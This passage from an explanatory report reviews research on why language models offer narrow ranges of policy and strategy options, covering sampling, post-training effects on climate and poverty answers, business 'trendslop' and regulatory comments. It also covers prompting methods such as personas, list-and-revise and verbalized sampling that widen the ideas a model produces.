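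Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied these token probabilities in 14 models. A few tokens usually have most of the probability. The rest is spread over a very long tail that mixes sensible continuations with nonsense. Each nonsensical token is extremely unlikely, but there are thousands of them, and a higher temperature makes them all more likely.

Suppose a sentence about flooding could sensibly continue with "build", which has a probability of 90%, or with one of four other words at 2% each. The remaining 2% is spread evenly over 20,000 tokens that make no sense.

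| Temperature | "Build" | Four other sensible words together | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 9% | 62% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 93% |

Most of the probability that "build" loses goes to nonsense. The four useful words gain a little at first, then lose that gain. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4o followed a similar pattern at higher temperatures in the fitness experiment.

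Software can discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, for example by keeping only the 50 most likely. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues found sensible tokens and nonsense mixed together far down the list, so a cutoff strict enough to remove the nonsense also removes good continuations.

They also tried a filter that admitted only tokens a judging model had found sensible, regardless of rank. They used it for just the first two tokens of each answer, yet average diversity reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no filter. The results varied a lot around these averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the gain suggests the models had sensible alternatives that the usual settings rarely reach.

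Small losses also compound over a long answer. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the sensible continuations at each of ten choices, the model can still produce only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the sensible answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Larger models ranked sensible tokens only slightly better than smaller ones, so using a larger model alone doesn't remove the problem.

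Temperature also can't correct a model that ranks the options in the wrong order. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model to flip a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Raising the temperature would bring the probabilities of heads and tails closer together, but heads would stay more likely at every setting. Yet when they asked the model to describe distributions like this one, it usually named the type and the numbers correctly. Without further training, the best method they tried removed only 19% of the sampling error.

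A planner may therefore find that a model can explain that flood plans should consider relocation as often as walls, but still proposes walls nearly every time. The coin test used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, but larger models without the extra training did no better on a harder set of distributions.

The chat format may narrow the answers further. Chat software puts hidden markers around each message to show who wrote it, and models learn during post-training to answer in that format. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these markers made answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. Users of an ordinary chatbot can't remove the markers.

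### How early items steer later ones

The causes described so far affect every new session in the same way. Within a session, the options already on the list also affect which ones the model adds next.

A plausible explanation is that lists in the training text tend to have a theme. A list that begins with an embankment and a dock wall is probably from an engineering report, where the third item is more likely to be a reservoir than a charge on riverside households. A model that has learned this pattern will continue its own list in the same way, even if it chose the embankment first by chance.

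Deng, Brucks and Toubia found a related effect when they told GPT-4o to answer as particular ordinary people. Separate sessions then differed more from each other, but each session became more fixated. Describing a person gives the model a theme before it writes the first item, much as starting a list with an embankment gives it a theme for the items that follow. This changes the instructions rather than the first item, so it is indirect evidence that one item steers the next.

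Earlier items can also make later ones more different. Zhang and colleagues collected human ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs of jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote one joke per request and 2.93 when it wrote several at once, since a model tends not to repeat a joke that is already in its context. Stories scored nearly the same either way (2.74 and 2.76), and poems rose only from 1.90 to 2.07.

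Planners could measure how much the first item affects the rest of a list by writing that item themselves. They could use a wall in 20 sessions and a buy-out of homes in 20 others, then compare the physical approaches in the later items. If the lists that start with a wall contain many more walls among their later items, that first item is influencing what the model suggests next.

### Whether models can leave familiar ground

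Some writers go further and argue that a language model can't produce a really new option at all. *Mean Articulation Machines* argues that models learn frequent patterns best and that the software then draws from the most likely words, so rare ideas almost never appear. On this account, ideas that contradict most of the training text are the least likely to appear. The paper concludes that models with the current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

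The paper's main business example is Apple's 2007 iPhone. Most of the industry assumed that a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, simple software, a plastic screen and the fastest mobile network. Apple rejected all five assumptions at once. The paper argues that a model trained on text from 2006 would have suggested a slightly better BlackBerry.

That is probably right about the model's first answer. If a model rejected each assumption in one answer out of ten, independently of the others, it would reject all five in one answer out of 100,000. But a morphological grid with these five dimensions and two values for each has 32 configurations, including the iPhone's, and a planner could read them all in a few minutes.

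The paper anticipates part of this reply, arguing that anyone can tell a model to reject an accepted belief, but nobody knows in advance which belief to reject. A grid avoids this problem when the list of beliefs is short, because the planner can examine every combination. It doesn't help if nobody thought to list the battery as a choice, and it doesn't show which of the 32 phones people will buy. These difficulties also apply to human planners and don't depend on how a language model works.

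Experiments also show that models can produce more correct answers than they usually give. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) put simple questions with many correct answers to two models. When asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the correct ones and a small Llama model gave 92%. A single answer covered only 6%, which is unavoidable when a question has many correct answers. In the Olmo study, the base model solved 56% of the school mathematics problems on one try. When it had 16 tries at each problem, it got at least one right on at least 94% of them.

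Listing known answers is different from inventing new ones. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) checked whether generated text had appeared in the training data. GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words, but models also built new sentences from familiar parts. For sequences longer than five words, their text was more novel than the human-written text used for comparison. New wording can still express an old idea, so this study also leaves open whether models can invent new answers.

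Mathematics is a much stronger test because a solution to an open problem can't simply be a familiar answer. *Mean Articulation Machines* describes even strong models as brittle on novel proofs and attributes much of their success to recombining known patterns. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Even without those three, the results contradict the claim that language models can only repeat or average what people have already written.

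Many human proofs recombine known techniques, and so did the iPhone, whose touchscreen already existed as a research idea. A defender of the paper could say that the proofs in OpenAI's manuscripts also recombine known techniques, but if recombination on this scale doesn't count as new, hardly any policy option would either.

The mathematics results do not show that models will find good new strategies. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so progress on 372 is a success rate of roughly 9%. Mathematicians can accept that rate because they can check a proof and discard the failures, but a city can't check a flood plan that way and may have to wait decades for a flood that tests it. The problems also came with precise questions, while a planner often has to work out what the question is. *Mean Articulation Machines*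 notes that no benchmark measures really novel strategy, so its prediction about strategic breakthroughs has not been properly tested.

A model's narrow default therefore doesn't prove that it lacks other options, so a planner has good reason to keep asking in different ways. The paper's stronger argument is that much useful knowledge is never written down. Suppose a farmer upstream would gladly let the river flood a low field but has told only a neighbour. A model might propose paying farmers to store water, but it has no information that this farmer would agree, so someone from the city has to go and ask.

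## What AI advice on policy and strategy leaves out

Unlike a farmer's unspoken willingness to let a field flood, most public policies and business strategies can appear in a model's training text, because people have written about them at length. Models still mention some of these policies and strategies far more often than others.

Organisations already use language models for policy and strategy work. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) notes that at least seven US federal agencies say they use AI tools to help analyse public comments on proposed rules, and that models are starting to help agencies refine proposals and predict how the public will react. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reviews two field experiments in which GPT-4 improved the product proposals of staff at Procter & Gamble and most of the work of consultants at Boston Consulting Group.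 But on one business case that required making sense of messy company data, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation, although their write-ups scored higher.

### Climate measures before and after post-training

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models about climate change to find out which measures the models favour. They wrote 64 versions of one question by combining four adjectives (such as "best" and "most promising"), four nouns (such as "action" and "pathway") and four goals (such as "survive climate change" and "resolve the climate crisis"). Each model answered each version 50 times, giving 92,800 answers.

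Most of the models came from eight open-weight families. The team compared base models with post-trained models of similar size and with larger ones. It also tested four models it calls "leading", which were the cheaper, faster versions on sale in early 2026: GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The last model was ClimateGPT, which its developers had trained further to answer questions about climate.

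GPT-5 mini picked out the key terms in every answer. The researchers sorted a sample of 12,000 terms into 48 topics, checking the groups by hand, and a program assigned the rest to the same topics. They then estimated how post-training changed the chance p that an answer mentions a topic:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β + (effect of the model family) + (effect of the wording).

Here α describes the base models and β is the shift after post-training. The left-hand side is the log odds, so post-training multiplies the odds by exp(β).

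Renewable energy gained the most. Its odds of appearing were about 44.7 times as high in large post-trained models as in small base models (β = 3.8, and exp(3.8) ≈ 44.7), so the figure includes the effect of model size as well as post-training. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as about 44.7 times more likely to appear, but the figure applies to odds, not frequencies. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 44.7 would give about 5 to 1. The topic would then appear in 83% of answers, or roughly eight times as often.

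Nuclear energy, "socio-political approaches" and "alternative economic systems" all became rarer. For nuclear energy, β was about −2, which would reduce a topic from 10% of answers to 1.5%.

The four leading models mostly followed the same pattern, often more extremely, mentioning popular topics in nearly every answer and others in almost none. But they mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing much more often than the smaller post-trained models did. A planner who has learned that models overlook nuclear energy may therefore be correcting for an omission that leading models no longer make.

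Peter and colleagues see a preference for technical fixes over social and political change. They cite the researcher O'Brien, who argues that climate targets require change in the practical, political and personal spheres. Their list of topics makes the result look a little less stark. The topic "socio-political approaches" covers only some of the political options, because carbon pricing, governance and state-led action are separate topics. Its most common terms were "collective action", "systemic change" and "political will", which are closer to conditions for acting than to courses of action, so an answer that omits "political will" loses less than one that omits a particular tax or law. The topic of alternative economic systems is also broader than its name suggests, since "green finance" was among its most common terms.

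### The same test on homelessness and poverty

The team repeated the comparison with questions about homelessness and poverty, using eight base models and eight larger post-trained ones. The 51,200 answers covered 64 topics. The average distance in meaning between the terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59, so post-training narrowed these answers too. The last column of the table applies each change to a hypothetical topic that a base model mentioned in 10% of its answers.

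| Topic | β | Odds multiplied by | 10% of answers would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 27 | 75% |
| Reskilling | 2.4 | 11 | 55% |
| Landlord reform | −3.1 | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

Peter and colleagues argue that this leaves decision-makers with too few options, because a basic income helps people pay for housing but does nothing about evictions or how landlords make money.

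But the result doesn't fit neatly with a preference for technical fixes, because a universal basic income is a large change to an economic system. In the climate study, "basic income" was a common term within the topic of alternative economic systems, which became rarer. The sharpening effect of preference training could explain both results, since it strengthens answers that are already common, regardless of their politics.

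The wording of the goals may also have contributed. One of the four was to "guarantee sufficient income and reliable shelter for all", which nearly describes a basic income. The base models received the same goal, but post-trained models have learned to follow requests more closely, so part of the increase may come from following the goal's wording literally.

### How much the question shaped the answers

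In both studies, the prompts asked for one answer in one sentence. A model that could describe forty climate measures should leave out nearly all of them when asked for the best one. A model that names renewable energy in all fifty answers has a fixed first choice, but it might still include nuclear energy and a dozen social measures in a list of twenty.

Peter and colleagues deliberately used vague words such as "best" to see whether models would interpret them the same way. The study is therefore good evidence about what models say when asked for a single recommendation, as many people do, but weaker evidence about the range of options they offer when asked for several. Asking the same models for twenty measures each and counting how many of the 48 topics they cover would show how wide that range is. This need not cost much, since the team paid less than £50 for outside computing, including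 all the answers from the larger models.

Every version of the prompt also asked for a "concrete" approach, action, pathway or solution, and some models took this to mean the building material. When asked how to survive climate change, the post-trained Olmo 3 model recommended a reinforced concrete structure. Another model's list of 15 ideas included zero-carbon concrete mixes and low-carbon cement. Even in its intended sense of "specific", the word discourages answers about collective action or systemic change. The base models' prompts contained it too, but it would probably have more effect on a model that follows instructions closely.

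The base models also received a different prompt, a sentence to complete that began "If I had to describe" and ended "I would write the following", while the post-trained models received a plain instruction. The first-person wording may have invited personal opinions. One base model replied with a plea to stop eating animals, and another with an attack on economic growth.

Base models are a debatable standard of comparison. Peter and colleagues chose them over a collection of human texts, which would have differed from model output in other ways, such as who wrote the texts and for whom. They also argue that the comparison is cautious, since a base model has already lost some of the variety in human opinion. They measured only terms relevant to the question, to avoid counting rambling as variety.

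These are good replies to the objection that base models are merely noisy, but they don't show that a base model mentions each measure as often as it deserves. Its training text probably overrepresents familiar measures. Peter and colleagues accept that the baseline can't show whether a topic is valid or useful, and say that people have to judge this from the research on each subject. A planner can use the study as a list of topics to check, but shouldn't try to reproduce the base models' proportions.

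### Two partial remedies

The team tried a list-and-revise prompt on the four leading models. They first asked each model for 15 ideas as short titles, then told it to make them bolder and more different from one another, and finally repeated the original request to describe the best approach in a sentence.

The final answers were somewhat more varied. Renewable energy and energy efficiency appeared a little less consistently. Mentions of alternative economic systems recovered a little, but most wordings of the question still produced almost none. Clean transport became rarer.

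Peter and colleagues scored only the final sentence of each exchange, so that they could compare it directly with the ordinary answers. Their scores therefore leave out the revised list of options, which a planner would want most. In the one conversation they print in full, that list included payments to farmers for storing carbon in soil, a ban on diesel fleets and legal liability for companies' supply chains. The final sentence mentioned none of these and instead recommended electrification, low-carbon materials, less methane, efficient construction and money for resilience. The test shows that making a list first does little to change a model's final recommendation, but it doesn't measure how much the prompt widens the list.

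ClimateGPT stayed closer to the base models than the leading models did, and its answers were among the most varied. They still overrepresented some topics and underrepresented others, especially alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues conclude that many smaller, specialised models may preserve a wider range of views than a few general ones, but one specialised model is limited evidence for this. ClimateGPT also differs from the leading models in size, age and developer, so its training on climate may explain little of its wider range. Fairer tests would compare it with the general model it was built from, or try a specialised model on homelessness.

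### Fashionable choices in business strategy

Business advice from language models may follow management fashions instead of the company's situation. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina describes a study she published with Romasanta and Thomas in March 2026. They call such advice "trendslop".

Researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, seven kinds of business dilemma and asked them to choose between two strategies. The dilemmas included whether to aim for short-term or long-term growth, and whether to use technology to replace workers' tasks or to support the workers. Over about 15,000 trials, the models usually chose the same side, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. They preferred long-term growth and supporting workers. These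 preferences often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons. Describing the company in detail reduced the biases only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

The researchers expected varied answers from models that weighed each situation, which holds only if the situations call for different answers. If supporting workers were the better choice for nine companies in ten, a careful consultant would also recommend it nearly every time. The small effect of the company descriptions is therefore more worrying than the uniform answers. A manager could test this more sharply by describing one company that will run out of cash in six weeks and another with ten years of reserves. If a model recommends long-term growth to both, it isn't using the descriptions.

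The researchers also supplied both options in each forced choice, so the test measured which one a model prefers, not which options it would suggest unprompted. A model that would always choose staff training over automation might still list both when a manager asks what to do about an ageing factory. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina still think models can be useful for suggesting alternatives and finding blind spots, provided managers know the models' leanings and challenge them.

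ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary advises managers to treat this as a warning sign and to analyse the risks and benefits of each strategy separately. Combining the strategies can be a real third option, but only once it is clear how the company would divide its money and staff between them.

When models supply the options themselves, fashion seems to affect the order. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests for ranked recommendations in several fields, such as what to invest in, what to study and which jobs to pursue. Models repeatedly put artificial intelligence first. They still list other suggestions, so the ranking does more harm to a reader who takes the top item than to one who reads the whole list.

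### A model that runs a battery company

In the trendslop study, models preferred the long term when they had to state a choice. Some of the newer models did nearly the opposite when Allen and McDonald had them run a simulated company. In the simulation, which comes from business schools, the player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first but will eventually decline. A new type brings in the rest and could grow quickly, but only after several years of research spending with no immediate return.

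Each year a model received the company's sales, finances, customer preferences and market news, and replied with 14 numbers for prices, sales forecasts and research budgets. The researchers changed the names of the company and its products so that models couldn't recall published advice on how to win. They tested 34 models and compared the results with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts.

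Models released around early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, did best and beat the students' average. Models from mid to late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than the students. Several of them earned high profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. In one run, GPT-5 recommended pausing all research on the new battery because it would take too long to pay off.

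The scoring counts heavily against that strategy. Allen and McDonald averaged total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the new battery, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. The two revenue measures reward growth, and they tended to rise and fall together in the models' runs (a correlation of 0.76). The standard prompt didn't say whether to aim for profit or growth, so a model that aimed for profit could earn a high profit and still score badly.

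Allen and McDonald anticipated this objection and reran the simulation with instructions that stressed the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. The o3-mini model, which had done best before, spent so much on the new battery that it lost money on the old one and was dismissed early. The stated goal therefore doesn't explain most of the gap, although the score still depends on how much weight one gives to growth.

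The comparison with students is also rough, because they were taking a course on innovation that covered this dilemma and they played at home. All the models are now about a year old or older, and Allen and McDonald suggest rerunning the simulation to see whether the decline continues.

The models also didn't have to invent options here, because the simulation determined which 14 numbers they could set. Both this study and the trendslop study tested GPT-5. A manager who had heard that models favour the long term might discount advice that does so, and then find that the same model's budget cuts long-term research to zero. It would be safer to check the wording of a strategy and its budget separately, because a bias in one doesn't predict a bias in the other.

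### Comments on proposed rules

Spangher and colleagues compared models' suggestions for US federal regulations with those of the people the rules would affect, which none of these studies does. Before a federal agency adopts a rule, it normally publishes a proposal and invites comments, and it has to respond to the significant ones. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, selected 558 rulemaking cases, and asked five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, how each proposed rule should change.

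Language models split the comments into separate claims and judged which ones made the same point. When the models had no extra help, such as personas or examples, 18% to 30% of their claims matched something a real commenter had said. The table compares GPT-5 mini's claims with people's.

| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
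| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Models also opposed a proposal outright in only 5.1% of their claims, compared with 30.4% of people's. An official who relied on a model would thus see many ways to adjust a rule but hardly any arguments for dropping it, even though dropping it is one of the options to consider.

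Part of this gap comes from the comparison. Asking how a rule should change implies that it will go ahead in some form. People who object to a rule also have more reason to comment than those who find it acceptable, so a representative sample of the public might oppose proposals less than 30.4% of the time. Neither point explains why the model argued so much about procedure and so little from experience.

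Models also spread their comments more evenly across a proposal's provisions than people did. They commented on 78% to 99% of the provisions, while people commented on 46% and concentrated on a few. Models would score higher on a simple measure of coverage, although the extra provisions they covered may be ones that nobody objects to.

The models' comments raised some groups' concerns much less often than others'. About three-quarters of labour unions' claims were about safety, compared with only 6% of the models' claims. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed with unions least often. GPT-5 agreed with unions 61% of the time and with industry 68% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B agreed with unions 26% of the time and with government bodies 47% of the time. Spangher and colleagues point out that other commenters often disagree with unions too. They call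 their benchmark descriptive and don't claim that the human comments are correct.

Likewise, a model's claim can have value even if no person made it. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were on a topic that people had raised but made a point that nobody else had. Some of these may be useful additions and others filler, but the matching doesn't show which are which.

The agencies' later decisions are a better guide to which points mattered. Among comments about provisions that an agency modified, it took wording directly from 10.8% and responded to another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions added to the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%. Scoring models only on the points that agencies adopted would show whether the models miss suggestions that officials found useful. Adoption has its own bias, since an agency may favour well-funded commenters, but it would be a more demanding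 standard than counting every comment equally.

Giving GPT-5 relevant facts drawn from comments on other rules raised the share of its claims that matched a human claim from 18.1% to 24.7%. Telling it to write as various interested groups raised the share only to 20.3%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the problem comes more from models lacking information about what these groups want to say than from a lack of instructions to speak for them.

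### When an omission is a fault

Any useful list of options has to leave some out. Peter and colleagues say that variety shouldn't be a goal for its own sake, because post-training also removes harmful answers, and that somebody has to decide which topics are valuable. How often a topic appears doesn't show whether it is valuable. A measure may be rare because it costs too much, failed where people tried it, or is known to few people.

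Whether an omission matters depends first on who is asking. A city housing office can't change the state pension, so a list without pension reform saves it time. A national finance ministry asking the same question about poverty could act on that option and should at least see it. The prompts in the homelessness study didn't say who would act on the answer, so the models couldn't make this distinction.

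Ritchey's three grounds for striking out a pair of values also apply to options that a model leaves out. A model can leave out an option that is contradictory or clearly can't work, but the people responsible should decide whether an option is too unfair or unpopular. If a model never mentions compulsory purchase, the council has no recorded reason to examine and no sign that the option is missing.

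Checking an extra option also takes time. Let c be the cost of a first check, p the chance that the option turns out better than the best one already on the list, and g the average gain if it does. The check is worthwhile when

p × g > c.

If examining an option takes two days of staff time, at a cost of €1,000, and the option has a 2% chance of saving €500,000, the expected gain is €10,000, so it is worth examining. If the whole decision is worth only €20,000, the expected gain is at most €400, and the option could be skipped. The probability is a guess, and people who find an option strange will tend to guess too low, so it helps to ask someone who has seen it tried.

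Lack of evidence is a weaker reason to leave out an option than it seems. Planners can look up the arguments for and against nuclear power stations and basic income schemes, because both have advocates, critics and a research literature. But the flood plan's conditional contracts to buy homes might have no record. If every city's model leaves them out, no city will try them, and there will never be evidence to justify including or rejecting them.

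## Asking for options in ways that widen the list

A planner can often get a wider list from the same model by changing the request. Some methods give separate sessions different starting points, while others keep a single session from producing only variations on its first idea. Researchers have tested most of these methods on product ideas, stories or puzzles, and have usually measured how varied the answers were without checking whether anyone could carry them out.

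### Giving each session a different persona

With a persona prompt, the user tells the model to answer as a described person. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia tested whether this makes ideas from different sessions less alike. They gave each of 99 GPT-4o sessions its own persona and kept it in place while the model proposed ten fitness products one at a time.

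They compared ordinary personas with creative ones. The ordinary personas, drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented descriptions, included a dairy farmer who sometimes hosts farm tours, a hospice nurse supervisor and an old lady who gossips about politicians online. The creative ones were well-known fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton, Fitbit and Lululemon.

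| | No persona | Fitness founders | Ordinary personas | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations covered by all ideas (of 810) | 89 | 164 | 208 | 208 |
| Categories covered by ten first ideas (of 28) | 8.71 | 12.32 | 14.05 | 14.29 |
| New categories per idea within a session (at most 3) | 1.023 | 0.985 | 0.875 | 1.020 |

With ordinary personas, 99 sessions covered as many combinations as 99 people did. Founder personas helped less, although people are often advised to have the model answer as someone like Steve Jobs. Deng, Brucks and Toubia suggest that people write about famous innovators together and in similar terms, so their names lead the model to related material. If they are right, a persona only changes where the model starts and doesn't give it the founder's talent.

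The overlap shows in the list of founders, which includes two founders of the cycling studio SoulCycle and three people from the fitness app Sweat. But nearly everyone on the list is tied to fitness, while the ordinary personas could have any occupation. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of fame from that of a shared industry. Ninety-nine famous people from unrelated fields might have done as well as ordinary personas such as the farmer and the nurse.

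The advantage of ordinary personas is smaller in newer models. Ordinary personas produced 198 combinations to the founders' 172 in GPT-5.6 Sol, and 215 to 196 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two kinds of persona produced equally varied first ideas. Newer models may follow any persona more closely, so that naming a founder now leads the model to ideas from that founder's speciality. For a planner, giving every session a different persona matters more than finding the best kind.

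Personas also have a drawback, shown in the last row of the table. With an ordinary persona, the model explored less as the session went on, presumably because a persona such as the farmer kept returning to farming. The drop was larger in the newer models, where founder personas also caused it. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of new categories per idea fell from 0.895 to 0.680 with ordinary personas and to 0.641 with founders. Leaving personas out is therefore better for anyone who plans to open only one session.

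### Writing short titles first

The list-and-revise prompt is a remedy for fixation. The model first writes ten ideas as short titles. It then revises the titles to make them bolder and more different from one another, and only then describes each idea in a sentence. A title gives the model less text to build on than a full description does, so the first idea should have less influence on the second. Telling the model to make the ideas different should also move it away from its most typical answers.

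Deng, Brucks and Toubia had 83 usable human participants for this test, so they cut the other groups to 83 as well. The prompt raised GPT-4o's total from 85 combinations to 152, and the number of new categories per idea from 1.023 to 1.354. First ideas from different sessions became only slightly more varied, as expected, because the method acts within a session. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first ideas became less varied, covering 7.11 categories instead of 9.14.

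The same procedure did not help people. Volunteers wrote ten short summaries on one page, then saw them again and were asked to make them more distinct. Their ideas covered 184 combinations, compared with 196 for people who had written one idea after another, and the ideas within each person's list were no more varied. The researchers compare this to the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. Another possible explanation is effort, because the instructions let volunteers keep an idea that already felt unique and add detail to it, which is less work than replacing it. Either way, a manager has little reason to expect this instruction alone to improve a workshop.

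Revision does much less when it comes after the list is finished. In a follow-up test, the researchers took finished lists that GPT-4o had written one idea at a time and asked it to make the ideas bolder and more different. This raised the total only from 85 combinations to 103, so revision alone explains little of the original gain. The rest could come from writing short titles, or from producing all ten ideas in one answer instead of ten. Asking for ten titles at once without revision would help separate these causes, but the researchers didn't test that. A planner should still ask for titles at the start rather than revise a finished list.

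### Using both methods together

Combining ordinary personas with the list-and-revise prompt gave the widest range. In the groups of 83, GPT-4o reached 240 combinations, 22% more than the 196 from people. Each session still added only 1.067 new categories per idea, about the same as GPT-4o with no special instructions. The revision roughly offset the narrowing that the personas caused, while the personas kept the sessions different from one another.

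Few planners will run 83 sessions, so the next table shows how many combinations the two newer models covered in ten sessions of ten ideas each, averaged over random groups.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 31 | 29 |
| Fitness founders | 51 | 49 |
| Ordinary personas | 53 | 51 |
| List-and-revise prompt | 52 | 52 |
| Ordinary personas and list-and-revise prompt | 68 | 63 |
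| Ten people, for comparison | 59 | 59 |

At this scale, the list-and-revise prompt does as well as ordinary personas and takes less preparation. With 99 sessions, personas produce many more combinations (198 to 144 in GPT-5.6 Sol and 215 to 135 in Gemini 3.1 Pro), because revised sessions without personas keep starting in similar places. So the list-and-revise prompt is better for a quick exercise, and a planner who can run ten or more sessions gains from using both.

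These counts measure only variety. The researchers didn't have anyone rate the ideas, and they leave the effect on feasibility and usefulness to later work. People may have had good reason to avoid some of the combinations that only the model produced.

### Borrowing from creativity methods

In the IDEAFix study, Carichon and colleagues tested a much larger set of instructions on a wider range of problems. They wrote 81 briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, on topics such as buying a train ticket online, promoting diversity in a university and parking, which was also the topic of Gettys's experiment. They gave these briefs to five models with 25 prompts.

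Two of the prompts were plain requests for ideas. Another 19 followed established methods such as brainstorming and TRIZ. These included C-K theory, in which designers move back and forth between what they know and concepts that nobody can yet judge true or false, and SCAMPER, a checklist of changes such as substituting, combining or removing parts. The researchers wrote the last four prompts for language models, to rule out obvious ideas. A model might sort its own ideas into categories and then look for ideas outside them, or just be told to avoid conventional categories.

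The table shows the plain prompts and, for each of four methods, the version that scored highest for novelty. Both scores are distances between embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Variety within the list | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, first version | 24.2 | 0.433 | 0.468 |
| Plain, second version | 19.2 | 0.420 | 0.474 |
| Written for language models | 23.6 | 0.460 | 0.525 |
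| TRIZ | 9.3 | 0.465 | 0.542 |
| C-K theory | 10.1 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| SCAMPER | 11.7 | 0.456 | 0.494 |

The gains are moderate, and the scoring probably exaggerates them. Novelty is an idea's distance from the nearest idea that the plain prompts had produced, so the plain prompts had little chance of scoring well on it. The variety score averages each idea's distance from its closest neighbour in the same list. Ideas in a longer list tend to be closer together, which favours TRIZ's nine ideas over the plain prompt's 24. The prompt written for language models gives the fairest comparison, because its lists were almost as long as the first plain prompt's. It still scored higher on variety, at 0.460 against 0.433.

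Carichon and colleagues report in their main text that every prompt based on a human method beat the plain ones by a statistically significant margin. This conflicts with their appendix, where they say that design thinking, C-K theory and SCAMPER struggled to do so. They suspect words such as "wild" and "unconventional" help more than the steps of any method, since some of their best prompts were only a few sentences long. A planner therefore doesn't need to learn C-K theory to write a good prompt.

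Even with the better prompts, the five models gave very similar answers, which leaned heavily towards digital technology. For a flood plan, this would probably mean many sensors and apps. The researchers also didn't have people judge whether the ideas were useful, and asking for wild ideas may well produce more options that the city has no power or money to carry out.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

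Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to get around raters' preference for typical text. The user asks for several answers instead of one, with a probability for each. One version of their prompt requests five responses, each with a probability below 0.10, so that the model skips the answers it is most likely to give. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a further step, in which software draws one answer according to the stated probabilities. That step suits a program that needs only one answer, but a planner would keep all five.

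The method should work because even the most typical answer to "name five options and say how likely each is" has to include more than the single favourite a model would typically give if asked for one. This prompt recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in the poem test on Tulu.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* later compared verbalized sampling with a tougher baseline, a plain request for every answer the model could think of, on simple questions with many correct answers. The table shows what share of the correct answers each model had given after up to 100 answers.

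| | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| The same request, with probabilities | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 77.6% | 89.3% |

Asking for probabilities helped the small Llama model a little and made GPT-4o worse. Much of the gain over ordinary prompting may therefore come from asking for several answers, which a planner who requests twenty options already does. But the questions had known answers, so the test did not measure whether asking for improbable options helps more on an open-ended problem. Trying this takes only a few extra sessions.

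The stated probabilities can also mislead readers. If a model writes "0.08" beside a plan to buy riverside homes, the number is its estimate of how often it would give that answer, not of how likely the plan is to work. That estimate may also be wrong, since Arabi and colleagues found that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to follow it. Planners should delete the numbers before passing the list on.

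### Random strings, new wording and other languages

Another method is to have the model base its choice on something arbitrary. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters and then use it to pick an answer. The models often added up the characters' code numbers, divided the total by the number of choices and used the remainder to pick one.

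Suppose a model has listed the flood grid's five physical approaches, numbered from 0 to 4, and writes the string "k7Qy". The standard codes for these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 121, which add up to 364. Dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 4, so the model develops the last approach, moving private homes. In another session, the model would write a different string and probably develop a different approach. Its tendency to choose walls has little effect, because it writes the string before working out which approach the string selects.

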